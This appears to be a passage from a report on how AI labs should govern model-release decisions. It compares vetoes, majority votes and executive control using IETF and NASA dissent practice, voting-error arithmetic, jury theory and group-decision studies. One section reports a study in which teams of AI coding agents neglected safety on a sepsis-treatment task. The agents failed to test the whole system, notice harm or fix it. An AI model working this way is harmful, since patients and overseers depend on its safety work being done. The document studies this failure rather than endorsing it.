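In one of Resnick's examples, a hundred people support a new protocol, but a few warn that it will congest the network because it has no way to slow down. Since nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus, even if all hundred say the document is ready. In another example, an engineer wants a more elegant algorithm, and the other experts explain why the familiar one is safer. The engineer then recruits a hundred colleagues, some from sales and marketing, to demand the change. They have no new information when the chair asks for it, so the chair may go ahead with the familiar algorithm over the objections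 of all hundred.

Under rough consensus, the nine researchers who favour the launch in the invented case couldn't win just by outnumbering the three who object. They would have to show why outsiders will lack the expertise to get past the filter, perhaps by hiring some to try and finding that they fail. If they showed this convincingly, the chair could approve the launch even if the three still objected. The IETF's rule therefore gives an objector less power than the consensus model does.

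A drawback of rough consensus is that somebody has to judge whether an answer to an objection is good enough. Resnick admits that it "relies heavily on the good judgement" of the chair, and that many IETF practices don't live up to its principles. If the chair of a lab's release committee also ran the product, one person would effectively make the decision, as in the executive model, but the process would take longer.

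### Why one objector might be enough

The case for a real veto is that a company can make up for a delay but not for a grave and irreversible harm. Suppose a delay would let the company fix the problem, if there is one. Stopping is then worthwhile, on average, when:

- chance that the objector is right × damage from a bad release > cost of the delay

OpenAI's 2026 governance framework counts damage of more than $1 billion from a single incident as severe. If a six-week delay costs the company $20 million, an objector who warns of $1 billion in damage needs to be right only one time in fifty to justify the delay. On these numbers, a well-informed reviewer could deserve a veto even if most of their objections were wrong.

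The result depends heavily on the numbers, though. If the delay costs $500 million, the same objector has to be right half the time. If the feared damage also rises to $200 billion, the objector again needs to be right only once in 400 times. This supports a veto for the gravest risks and counts against one for ordinary product complaints. The argument also applies only to informed reviewers, since a person who objects to every launch gives no information about any of them.

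The history of spaceflight gives the argument some support. NASA's *Dissenting Opinions* acknowledges past mishaps and tragedies in which people had technically sound objections that decision-makers never heard. The 1986 Challenger launch is the best-known case of engineers losing such a dispute. But a guaranteed hearing might have been enough in cases where decision-makers never heard the objection. A veto is needed only where the people in charge would hear the objection and go ahead anyway.

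### What can go wrong with a veto

Delay is the obvious drawback. In *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a seminar at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023) use the word "churn" for disputes that drag on, such as when somebody's threat to file a formal dissent holds up a decision. However, they say churn most often occurs when managers have accepted a risk and people go on disagreeing without filing anything. A formal objection with a deadline might therefore save time by forcing somebody to settle the matter.

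A veto also puts great pressure on whoever uses it. The three dissenters in a six-to-three vote at least share that pressure, but a lone reviewer who blocks a launch is visibly the reason hundreds of colleagues have to wait, and may eventually give in without changing their mind. Resnick describes people who run out of energy and say, "Forget it, do what you want", which a careless chair might record as agreement.

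Reviewers with vetoes may also bargain with each other. Resnick calls this "horse-trading", in which each side drops its objection to the other's proposal and the group ends up with two unsolved problems instead of one. At a lab, the cyber reviewer might accept a weak filter in return for the biology reviewer's support on something else. They might also agree on a phrase such as "enhanced monitoring", which each can interpret differently. Everyone can sign it because it doesn't commit the company to a particular number of staff.

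Finally, managers may gain control of the veto by choosing who holds it. Even at NASA, a project's manager must agree to the appointment of the project's engineering technical authority. A chief executive who picks a lab's reviewers could give the veto to people who would never use it. Reviewers can also misuse the veto by blocking a launch to win a bigger budget or settle a grudge.

Resnick responds to the pressure on holdouts by attaching the block to the problem instead of the person. If a reviewer gives up, or raises a serious point and then disappears, the group still has to answer the point. Requiring reasons also makes it harder to hold up a launch for private purposes. Older guidance in NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* does not count "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" as a real dissent. To guard against capture, the Collective Intelligence Project suggests that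 an outside organisation could hold a "golden share", which would let it stop a company that violates its mission in specified ways. An outsider would be harder to intimidate but would know less about the filter.

These repairs would make a veto much safer but also narrower. NASA itself lets a project manager proceed "at risk" while a disagreement with a technical authority goes up the hierarchy, as long as the next level of management knows. Enough exceptions like this would reduce the reviewer's veto to a right to be heard.

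### The case for one person in charge

A chief executive can watch the researchers break the filter in the morning and decide what to do by the evening. That speed matters most when the company has to withdraw a model already in use. But a lab can let many people halt an activity quickly without letting any one person start it alone. OpenAI already expects its working staff to pause certain activities when they can't rule out a security breach.

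A better argument for a single executive is clear responsibility. When a committee votes six to three for a launch that goes wrong, each of the six can blame the other five. NASA's rules include many checks, but they avoid this problem by leaving the program or project manager "ultimately responsible" for safety and success. A person who knows they will be blamed for a disaster may read the test results more carefully. This works only if somebody can hold that person to account afterwards.

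One leader can also make decisions that fit together. A release affects how many staff watch for misuse, how much computing power remains for research, and what the company promises its customers. A committee could approve the release one week and refuse to pay for the monitoring the next. Linux shows that central control can produce reliable work. As the Collective Intelligence Project notes, a "benevolent dictator for life" oversees its core, while Debian, a widely used version of Linux, runs as a constitutional democracy. But people who dislike how that leader, Linus Torvalds, runs Linux can legally copy the code and start a rival project. Staff at a closed AI lab can't put the same pressure on their leader, because they can't take the model with them.

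The most important safety argument for a single executive is that a secure leader can accept a loss that a committee would avoid. Committee members often represent departments with their own targets, and none may want to be the one who gave up the revenue. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that there is "a very clear economic advantage" to having the best model on the market for longer, while more testing after training gives the company more confidence that a launch is safe. Someone has to decide how much of that advantage to give up for more testing.

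A famous corporate example is Johnson & Johnson's 1982 recall of Tylenol, a painkiller. After seven people in the Chicago area died from capsules that someone had laced with cyanide, the chief executive, James Burke, withdrew about 31 million bottles across the United States, at a cost of more than $100 million. Burke worked with a small group of executives, so the decision was not quite his alone. He could also justify the loss by citing the seven deaths, whereas the head of an AI lab would have to accept a loss before any harm had occurred. Anthropic's choice to hold Claude back in 2022 and OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra are closer to that situation, but neither company has said that one person made the decision.

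Founders have defended this kind of control mainly on business grounds. Mark Zuckerberg told Facebook's staff in 2019 that he would have lost his job several times if he hadn't controlled the company's votes. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, have publicly praised limits on their own power. Altman said in 2023 that nobody should trust any one person with AI, and that it was important that OpenAI's board could fire him. After a crisis at OpenAI later that year, Amodei told TIME that Anthropic's "checks and balances" made a similar one much less likely at his company.

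### Error, interest and yes-men

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned five days later after pressure from Microsoft, the company's main investor, and from staff who held valuable shares. Whether or not the board was right about Altman, its power to fire the CEO is a poor check on ordinary release decisions, because directors can't use it without wrecking the company. Boards rarely fire CEOs anyway. A researcher told the Kellogg School of Management (2012) that directors "do not really challenge the CEO", and that this norm had persisted as more women and minorities joined boards.

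A leader with no effective check can release a model because they made a mistake or because the launch will raise the value of their shares. A chief executive who is free to give up $100 million is also free to refuse any sacrifice. The argument from commercial sacrifice therefore depends on having the right person in the job, and the executive model includes no way to select that person.

It also affects what the leader hears. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that employees can have a reason to agree with their boss even when the boss wants the truth. The economist Robin Hanson explains the model in *Why Yes Men* on Overcoming Bias. A boss has a rough estimate of something and pays an employee to find a better one. If nobody will learn the true answer, the boss can judge the employee's work only by how close it comes to the rough estimate, so the employee gains by finding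 out what the boss already thinks.

Suppose one of the three researchers believes that there is an 80 percent chance that outsiders will get past the filter within a month. The chief executive has hinted that it is more like 10 percent. A researcher paid to come close to the executive's view would blend the two:

- report = weight on own evidence × 80 + weight on the executive's hint × 10

The researcher reports 31 percent if the weights are 0.3 on the evidence and 0.7 on the hint. If the researcher knows exactly what the executive thinks, the weight on the evidence falls to zero and the executive learns nothing new from the report. Worse, an executive who doesn't realise this may treat the agreement as independent confirmation.

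In Prendergast's model, a firm may do better by not tying pay to such judgments at all, because its workers then stay honest, though it loses a way to make them work hard. The urge to conform also tends to make decisions in the model more centralised. If this happened at a lab, a chief executive could end up making more decisions alone, with less of the information needed to make them well.

Hanson points out that a boss in Prendergast's model should hide their opinion until the employee has reported, but real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions obvious. A chief executive does this, for example, by announcing a launch date before the tests finish. Hanson suggests that bosses want visible agreement because their own superiors, investors or customers judge them by it.

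Newer evidence suggests that bosses do penalise disagreement, though for a slightly different reason. NC State's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line* (2025) describes two studies of how leaders treat staff who raise concerns. One surveyed 315 pairs of leaders and followers in China three times over six weeks. In the other, 528 American adults imagined being a corporate leader and read about an employee whose behaviour the researchers varied. In both, leaders saw employees who challenged them as a threat and gave them less power, unless those employees also helped the leader a great deal, for instance with a heavy workload. The three researchers might therefore get a better hearing if they worked late on the filter first, but a lab should consider safety evidence whether or not the people presenting it have helped the boss.

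Defenders of executive control can reply that companies don't have to pay people this way. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that a well-designed contract can get employees both to work hard and to tell the truth. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, replies that firms full of yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real problem lies in government. Block's argument is plausible for a restaurant chain, which soon finds out that customers hate the food, but much weaker for a rare disaster that mostly hurts outsiders, because the company can profit for years before there is evidence of the danger. Bénabou, in *Groupthink*, finds that denial of bad news spreads through a group when that denial harms the other members. In his model, leaders pass both realism and delusion down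 a hierarchy, so a chief executive who accepts bad news may make the whole company more honest.

### An executive who must answer in writing

Much of this objection applies to an executive who can ignore dissent but not to one who must answer it in writing. NASA puts the dissent and management's decision on it in the project's record and gives the dissenter the decision. A dissenter who is still unhappy can appeal up to the Administrator, who heads the agency.

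NASA came close to this arrangement in 2006, when deciding whether to fly the space shuttle Discovery. Foam falling from a fuel tank had fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia three years earlier, and engineers worried about 37 small foam ramps on Discovery's tank. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* reported that the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and the chief engineer, Chris Scolese, both voted "no go". Michael Griffin, the Administrator, decided to fly with the support of other senior officials. O'Connor and Scolese signed the flight certificate but crossed out the words of agreement and wrote down their reasons. They thought the risk of losing the shuttle was unacceptable, but they didn't appeal because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station and wait for rescue.

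Under the consensus model, either man's "no go" would have stopped the flight. Instead, their votes sent the decision to Griffin, which O'Connor said was part of his purpose. The discussion also distinguished danger to the vehicle from danger to the crew, a difference that a vote count would have hidden. Discovery flew that July and returned safely. One safe landing can't show that the risk was small, so it doesn't prove Griffin right, but the record shows what he knew and which risk he accepted.

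A written record also weakens the incentive to agree with the boss in Prendergast's model. If the researcher records that outsiders will probably break the filter within a month, the company can check the prediction against what happens instead of against the chief executive's opinion. It could then reward people who disagreed with the chief executive and were right. This works better for frequent, visible events than for catastrophes, because nobody wants to wait for a catastrophe to test a prediction.

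When a leader hears objections also matters. Before Artemis II flew, the former astronaut Charles Camarda objected to reusing a heat shield design without first testing the new flight path on an uncrewed mission. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, who had helped NASA review the shield, thought the agency had done enough, according to Scientific American. A press report quoted in Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions* describes a meeting that NASA's Administrator, Jared Isaacman, arranged between the two men and the agency's experts. Isaacman said at the start that he had accepted the decision to fly and hoped the meeting would ease their concerns. The discussion may have been serious, but it came too late to inform his decision. If a lab wants objections to influence a launch decision, it should require its chief executive to answer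 them before making that decision.

OpenAI's framework includes no such duty. Adding one would cost little time and would leave the final decision with the chief executive.

### Where the positions part

Most supporters of all three models would accept testing, frank discussion and written reasons. They disagree first about which rule makes fewer serious mistakes. Supporters of consensus expect one informed objector to catch dangers that a majority would miss, and accept more wrongful withholding in return. Supporters of a binding vote expect individual errors to cancel out across the group. Supporters of an executive trust a capable leader to weigh the evidence better than a committee.

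The models also differ in how well they protect dissent after a decision. A reviewer's veto lets a dissenter block a decision beforehand, but it doesn't protect someone who drops an objection under pressure and later finds new evidence. Under the binding-decision model, people who opposed a launch are expected to help with it, and the model's supporters have to show that those people will still speak up. Under a single executive, continued dissent depends on whether people can take objections above the executive without losing their jobs.

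The last disagreement is about whom the decision-maker answers to. A reviewer with a veto may be bound by professional standards, or may answer to an outside body or to the manager who appointed them. A committee could answer to staff, as Lenin's party leaders were supposed to answer to party members. A chief executive answers to a board whose directors may depend on investors. The same voting or veto rule could lead to very different release decisions depending on who can remove the people using it.

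## Which rule makes fewer wrong release decisions

Suppose everyone who decides on a release wants the same thing, and they disagree only because they notice different evidence and make different mistakes. Choosing between majority voting, vetoes and executive control is then largely a matter of arithmetic, because each rule combines the same fallible judgments in a different way.

### Hierarchies, polyarchies and committees

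*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two extreme forms of organisation by the errors they produce. Their *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) adds committees to the comparison.

In a hierarchy, a project moves up a chain of levels, and a refusal at any level stops it. In a polyarchy, any member can approve a project alone, and a second member evaluates it only if the first rejected it. In a committee, all n members evaluate each project, and the committee accepts it if at least k of them approve.

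Each form rejects some good projects and accepts some bad ones. For a lab, these errors are wrongful withholding and wrongful release. Raising k makes wrongful release rarer and wrongful withholding more common.

The consensus model is close to a committee in which k equals n, if a reviewer who maintains no objection counts as approving. The unilateralist's curse arises in a polyarchy. OpenAI's chain from testers to advisory group to leadership isn't a hierarchy in this sense, because leadership can release a model that the advisory group wanted to hold back.

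Sah and Stiglitz assume that the members share one goal, have equal skill and err independently. They also assume that members pass on only a yes or a no, because people can never share everything they know. All four assumptions are doubtful at an AI lab, but they are a useful starting point.

### Five reviewers

Imagine five independent reviewers. Each approves a safe model with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured how often real reviewers get such judgments right. If p is the chance that one reviewer approves, then:

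- chance of release = sum, for j from k to 5, of C(5, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(5 − j)

C(5, j) is the number of ways to pick j reviewers out of five. Under majority rule, k is 3. For an unsafe model, p is 0.2:

- exactly three approve: 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 0.0512
- exactly four approve: 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0064
- all five approve: 0.2⁵ = 0.0003

The total is 0.0579, so the majority wrongly releases 5.8 percent of unsafe models. For a safe model, p is 0.9:

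- exactly three approve: 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.0729
- exactly four approve: 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.3281
- all five approve: 0.9⁵ = 0.5905

These add up to 0.9914, so the majority wrongly withholds 0.9 percent of safe models. The same calculation gives the results for the other rules.

| Rule | Wrongful release | Wrongful withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five can release | 67% | 0.001% |
| One person decides | 20% | 10% |
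| Three of five must approve | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| Four of five must approve | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| All five must approve | 0.03% | 41% |

A lab that decides by majority vote releases fewer unsafe models and holds back fewer safe ones than a lab with a single decider. A lab that requires unanimity almost never releases an unsafe model, but it holds back four in ten safe ones.

A hierarchy of five reviewers would have the same error rates as unanimity but need fewer reviews, because a model that fails early goes no further. If one model in ten is unsafe, the hierarchy needs about 3.8 reviews per model on average, against five for the committee. But the hierarchy's reviewers work one after another, so a safe model could take much longer to be approved.

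Majority rule's advantage depends on reviewers spotting danger more often than they miss it. Suppose a risk is so unfamiliar that each reviewer approves an unsafe model 60 percent of the time. A majority would then release 68 percent of unsafe models, compared with 60 percent for one reviewer deciding alone and about 8 percent under unanimity. This is a strong argument for vetoes on unfamiliar risks, where a lab has little reason to trust the typical reviewer.

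### How strict the vote should be

Suppose a lab considers a thousand models, of which a hundred are unsafe. With a majority vote, it wrongly releases about six and wrongly withholds about eight. With unanimity, it wrongly releases almost none but wrongly withholds 369.

Switching from majority to unanimity prevents 5.76 wrongful releases and causes 361 more wrongful withholdings. The switch is worthwhile only if one wrongful release does more than about 63 times as much harm as one wrongful withholding (361 ÷ 5.76).

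Requiring four approvals out of five is often better than requiring a majority or unanimity. It is the best of the three rules when a wrongful release is between about 13 and 461 times as bad as a wrongful withholding. At a ratio of 63, majority and unanimity do equally well, but both do much worse than four out of five.

The reason is easier to see from the odds. Before the vote, the odds are 9 to 1 that a model is safe. Each approval multiplies them by 4.5, because a reviewer is 4.5 times as likely to approve a safe model as an unsafe one (0.9 ÷ 0.2). Each refusal multiplies them by 0.125 (0.1 ÷ 0.8). The odds after each result are:

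- three to two in favour: 9 × 4.5³ × 0.125² = 12.8 to 1
- four to one in favour: 9 × 4.5⁴ × 0.125 = 461 to 1

A lab should release a model when the odds that it is safe are greater than the ratio of the harm from a wrongful release to the harm from a wrongful withholding. If that ratio is 50, a three-to-two vote isn't enough, but a four-to-one vote is. Two of the earlier examples that weighed a delay against a disaster had ratios of 50 and 400. If a mistaken "no" only causes delay, requiring four votes out of five is the best rule in both cases.

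Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that a committee should require more agreement when it faces a worse set of projects. If three models in ten were unsafe instead of one, unanimity would start to beat majority rule at a cost ratio of about 16 instead of 63. A rule that is sensible for ordinary launches could therefore be too lax for a special committee that sees only a lab's most dangerous models. They also find that when the two kinds of individual error are equally likely, the best rule moves closer to a simple majority as members become more skilled, so better reviewers can reduce the need for vetoes.

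Adding reviewers can help even more than changing the threshold. With nine reviewers, six of whom must approve, wrongful release falls to 0.3 percent while wrongful withholding stays at 0.8 percent. In the invented case about the filter, the release committee voted for the launch by exactly six to three. On these figures, the odds that the model is safe would be about 146 to 1. But the calculation gives every vote the same weight, even though the people who have broken the filter know something the others don't.

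### Overrides and shared mistakes

The binding-decision model makes the committee's vote final. Suppose instead that a chief executive overrides one "no" in ten, and does so as often for unsafe models as for safe ones:

- wrongful release = 0.058 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.058) = 0.152

When an executive overrides some of the majority's rejections at random, wrongful release rises from 5.8 percent to about 15 percent, while wrongful withholding falls only from 0.86 to 0.77 percent. About 92 of every hundred models the majority rejects are unsafe, so a random override will usually release an unsafe one. An executive with excellent private information could do better, but Ousterhout's poor record with overrides at his start-ups suggests that many executives would not.

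A veto has the opposite effect. If a release needs approval from both the majority and an executive as skilled as the reviewers, wrongful release falls to 1.2 percent, but wrongful withholding rises to about 11 percent. A lab that wants the chief executive to have the last word can therefore make that arrangement much safer by letting the executive block launches but not force them.

The reviewers may also fail together. They might read the same test report, share a manager or hold the same shares. Suppose that 30 percent of the time all five share a single judgment, and that they judge independently the rest of the time:

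- wrongful release by majority = 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.058 = 0.10

When reviewers share the same judgment 30 percent of the time, the rate of wrong approvals under majority rule rises to about 10 percent. Under unanimity it rises far more in proportion, from 0.03 percent to 6 percent. Requiring approval from more such reviewers couldn't bring the rate below 6 percent, because 30 percent of the time they would all still decide as one person.

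A lab might therefore gain more from one reviewer who runs separate tests than from a stricter vote among people who all read the same summary. The outside assessors that OpenAI announced in November 2026 could help if they look for problems independently, but they would help much less if they mainly check the company's own results.

### Reviewers who vote strategically

The figures so far assume that reviewers vote honestly. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed why a sensible juror might not. Under unanimity, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror with doubts may reason that if the others are all convinced, the defendant is probably guilty, and so vote to convict. If several jurors do this, each is relying on the others for evidence they don't have, and the jury can convict an innocent person more often than it would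 under majority rule.

A release committee could make the same mistake. A reviewer who has seen a worrying test knows that a "no" matters only if the other four approve. If those four vote honestly, the odds are still 461 to 1 that the model is safe. A reviewer who thinks a wrongful release is ten times as bad as a wrongful withholding should then approve despite the test.

The other reviewers can work this out too, so some of them will also approve with doubts, and their approvals become less informative. The process settles where a doubtful reviewer is indifferent between the two votes:

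- 9 × (a ÷ b)⁴ × 0.125 = cost ratio

Let a be the chance that a reviewer approves a safe model, and b the chance that a reviewer approves an unsafe one. Both include reviewers who have doubts but approve anyway. The results depend heavily on how bad the reviewers think a wrongful release would be.

| Cost ratio in the reviewers' minds | Doubters who approve anyway | Wrongful release | Wrongful withholding |
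|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | 12% | 20% |
| 10 | 43% | 4.9% | 25% |
| 100 | 12% | 0.2% | 37% |
| Above 461 | None | 0.03% | 41% |

At a ratio of 5, unanimity is worse than an honest majority on both errors. At a ratio of 10, it still holds back a quarter of safe models and has lost nearly all its safety advantage. But reviewers have no reason to hide their doubts when they think a wrongful release is more than 461 times as bad as holding back a safe model. Strategic voting is therefore a serious objection to vetoes over ordinary product risks, but a weak one to vetoes over catastrophic risks if reviewers regard those risks as catastrophic.

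*Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries and a higher threshold of reasonable doubt than earlier work, found that people vote strategically, but generally less than Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. Asking people to vote in turn may not prevent strategic voting, since in theory it can persist even when later voters see the earlier votes.

Discussion before the vote may help more. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds such discussion, or the possibility of a mistrial, to the theory. It identifies general conditions under which each juror's best choice is to vote honestly, and shows that unanimity then does better than any other rule. A lab's equivalent of a mistrial would be to send a disputed model back for more tests. A single "no" would then have much milder consequences than if it withheld the model for good, so a doubtful reviewer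 would have less reason to suppress that vote.

A lab can also keep the veto without making every doubt a veto. *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, by Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, reports experiments in which majority rule with veto power did better than plain unanimity. Under this rule, a voter can approve, vote no or veto, and a proposal passes if it has a majority and nobody vetoes it. A reviewer with one odd test result could vote no, while a reviewer who had broken the filter could veto the launch. The results also suggest that the way organisers describe the veto affects how people vote, so a lab would need to say clearly what each vote means.

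### Deciders who need willing staff

A lab's reviewers and executives may have different goals as well as different evidence. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2005; final version 2009) studies what happens when the person who chooses a project depends on someone else to carry it out. The decider knows more about the projects than the implementer does. Both have favourite projects, and success depends on the choice and on how hard the implementer works.

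Disagreement between a chief executive and the staff can improve the choice, as an invented example shows. A successful launch is worth 100 to the company, and the chief executive personally gains another 20 if the company launches now and succeeds, perhaps because a conference is approaching. If the staff put in full effort, the evidence gives an immediate launch a 50 percent chance of success and a launch in six weeks a 55 percent chance.

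- launch now, obedient staff: 0.50 × 120 = 60
- launch in six weeks: 0.55 × 100 = 55

The chief executive goes ahead with the launch against the evidence. Suppose the staff work less hard on it because they think it is a mistake, and this reduces its chance of success to 40 percent.

- launch now, reluctant staff: 0.40 × 120 = 48

Waiting has become the better choice for the chief executive too. Landier and colleagues call this "passive resistance" and find that some disagreement in the chain of command can prevent bad decisions. This disagreement also makes the decision-maker more credible. If a chief executive known for wanting quick launches orders a delay, staff can infer that the evidence for waiting is strong.

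However, staff who dislike a decision work less hard on it, even when it is right. The three economists conclude that dissent is most likely to be worth this loss of effort when information is valuable and the outcome is very uncertain, as is the case with many release decisions.

The best theoretical argument against strict unity of action is that if a company could guarantee full effort whatever its leaders decided, they would have less reason to decide well. But a lab shouldn't want half-hearted work on a safeguard after a launch, because people outside the lab would bear much of the harm. It would do better to make leaders secure cooperation before the launch decision. For example, the lab could require the monitoring team to state before the vote whether it can run the safeguards as planned, and make the launch depend on the answer.

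Landier, Sraer and Thesmar also apply their model to a trading floor, where a trader picks an asset and a risk manager approves or rejects it. They ask when this arrangement fails. A safety reviewer resembles the risk manager more than the reluctant implementer, because the reviewer can refuse openly instead of working slowly.

### Whether groups use what their members know

A committee can make better decisions than it would by just counting votes if its members tell each other what they know. Psychologists have used "hidden profile" experiments to test how well groups do this. The evidence for the best option is split among the members, so nobody can identify it alone, but the group can by combining what its members know.

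Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best on the full evidence. When every member had read everything, 83 percent of groups chose that candidate. In other groups, each member saw only some of the best candidate's good points, although the group together still had all the evidence. Only 18 percent of these groups chose the best candidate. Their members mostly discussed information they all already had.

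The result has held up well. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups mentioned shared facts about two standard deviations more than facts only one member knew. Groups that discussed more of the unshared facts made better decisions. Whether groups met in person or by computer made no clear difference.

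This is a problem for any rule that relies on open debate. Reviewers can speak freely and still spend an hour on the test scores that everyone has read, then two minutes on the attack that only three of them have seen. A hidden profile resembles the case in the arithmetic above where each reviewer is more likely than not to miss the danger. In that case, a majority vote makes a wrong decision more likely.

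Disagreement at the start of the discussion helps. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt et al., 2006) reports an experiment in which 135 three-person groups chose among four job candidates in a hidden-profile task. The researchers formed the groups according to which candidate each member preferred beforehand. Groups that began by agreeing on the wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began divided did better, even when every member's favourite was wrong. They discussed the evidence more intensively and with less bias towards what they already knew and preferred.

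The finding supports including dissenters on a release committee even if they are often wrong. It also suggests a lab should collect each reviewer's written judgment before the meeting and before the chief executive states a preference.

### Real dissent and assigned dissent

Some companies appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group prefers. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared this with sincere disagreement. It tested three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own view was unknown, one who already held the assigned view, and one who believed the opposite. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions from the group than any of the three.

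In another experiment published that year, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. People may have felt they had dealt with the opposing view because they had heard someone role-play it. A lab that dismisses its most stubborn critics and asks a loyal manager to play the sceptic could therefore become more confident without learning anything. However, these experiments measured people's thoughts and proposals, not whether a group correctly judged a danger.

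A group with an assigned critic can still do better than one that only tries to agree. *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) compared three methods by giving groups of MBA students a business case. Consensus groups talked until they reached a decision everyone could accept. In devil's advocacy groups, half the members made a proposal and the other half attacked it. In dialectical inquiry groups, the second half also had to develop a rival plan from opposite assumptions.

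Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, two forms of structured conflict, both led to recommendations that judges rated higher than those from consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry also brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to work together again and more ready to accept the decision. In a lab, structured conflict could therefore lead to better release decisions but less careful monitoring, because staff may be less willing to carry out the decisions.

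Schweiger and colleagues used "consensus" to mean a way of discussing a problem, not a rule for making decisions. A safety reviewer with a formal veto can still argue fiercely, so the study doesn't show that vetoes lead to bad decisions. It is evidence against having a chair ask for agreement early and treat disagreement as a failure of the meeting.

A lab could combine these findings without choosing a voting rule. For the model that finds security holes, the three researchers could write a full plan for a six-week delay and attach their attacks on the filter, while the product team wrote a plan for launching now. Each side would have to state its assumptions about the skill of outside attackers. The committee would then compare two proposals, each from people who believed in it, instead of one proposal and a list of worries.

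### Teams of AI agents

AI agents now do much of the labs' own work, and they too can neglect safety when they work in groups. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The software couldn't meet both its safety target and its cost target. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. On a news recommendation task, the same model's safety score was only 3 points lower with a team.

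Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely than agents working alone to test the whole system, notice harm and try to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the gap between teams and single agents. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification plus a safety lead with authority to change any part of the system.

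Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models, and their agents built software instead of voting on a release, so the results don't show how a lab's human committee would behave. They are still relevant if a lab asks a team of agents to prepare the committee's evidence, because nine agents may examine the whole system less carefully than one would.

### Discipline after the vote

None of the error rates in the worked example depends directly on what people do after the vote. If five reviewers vote three to two to release an unsafe model, that is a wrongful release whether the two dissenters help with the launch, complain to colleagues or write to a newspaper. Unity of action can affect how well the safeguards work and how soon someone corrects the mistake, but the error rates don't measure either. A binding decision lowers the error rates only by binding the chief executive, which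 rules out the overrides that raised wrongful release to 15 percent.

Discipline could still affect the errors indirectly. If staff expect to defend every launch in public, they might argue harder beforehand, or they might keep quiet to avoid a reputation for objecting. If losing a vote has no consequences for them, they might give their honest opinion more freely, or prepare less carefully. There are theoretical reasons to expect each of these effects, but the experiments above don't settle the matter because most of them follow a group through only one decision.

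No published study appears to have compared majority voting, vetoes and executive control on decisions to release AI models. None seems to have kept the debate and voting rule the same while varying only what the losers had to do afterwards. Most of the evidence comes from students choosing job candidates or solving business cases, where the researchers knew the right answer in advance. Labs rarely have a known right answer, and their reviewers have careers and shares at stake.

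A lab could run a fairly good test itself by planting known weaknesses in some models and giving several committees the same evidence about them, split among the members as it would be in practice. Some committees would vote by majority, some would need four approvals out of five, and in others one executive would decide. Half of each kind would let the losers keep arguing after the decision, and half would require them to support it. The lab would need to run many rounds with the same people, because discipline could affect wrongful releases only by changing what the losers of one vote were willing to say before the next.

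## Whether safety dissent can survive a binding release decision

The committee has voted six to three, and on Monday the company will start selling access to the model that finds security holes. The three researchers who voted no still expect outsiders to get past the model's filter. They can record their objection in the company's files, appeal to a higher body such as the board, decline to work on the launch, speak publicly, or resign.

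A lab that promises to protect dissent should specify which of these it means. Otherwise it could keep its promise by filing dissenters' memos and still dismiss anyone who did more than write one.

### The five options under Lenin's rule

In 1906, Lenin held that party members could make any criticism that didn't disrupt a definite action the party had decided on. Under this rule, staff at an AI lab could clearly record an objection to a model's release, because filing a memo doesn't stop the launch.

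Lenin's rule also allows appeals to a higher body. In 1904 Lenin himself complained that his opponents were preventing an appeal to the party congress. An appeal disrupts nothing if the launch goes ahead while the higher body considers the appeal. But if the launch has to wait for the ruling, everyone with a right to appeal holds a temporary veto, which Lenin's rule would not allow.

Declining to work on the launch is harder to judge. Lenin wrote about what members may say, and didn't discuss a member who stays at home during the campaign. If unity of action only means not obstructing, a researcher can ask for other work as long as somebody else can take over. Urging colleagues to refuse would resemble urging people not to vote, which Lenin forbade. If the researcher understands the filter's weakness better than anyone, their absence would make the launch more dangerous, so the lab can fairly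 ask them to hand over what they know before they move.

Whether public criticism is allowed depends on its subject and timing. An article arguing that all labs should publish their filter tests would not disrupt the launch, but a post on Monday morning telling hospitals not to buy the model would. Lenin wanted his side to be free to criticise congress decisions at public meetings, so his rule allows more public criticism than the confidentiality terms in many employment contracts. Publishing the method for getting past the filter raises a separate problem, because it could hurt strangers whether or not it disrupted the launch.

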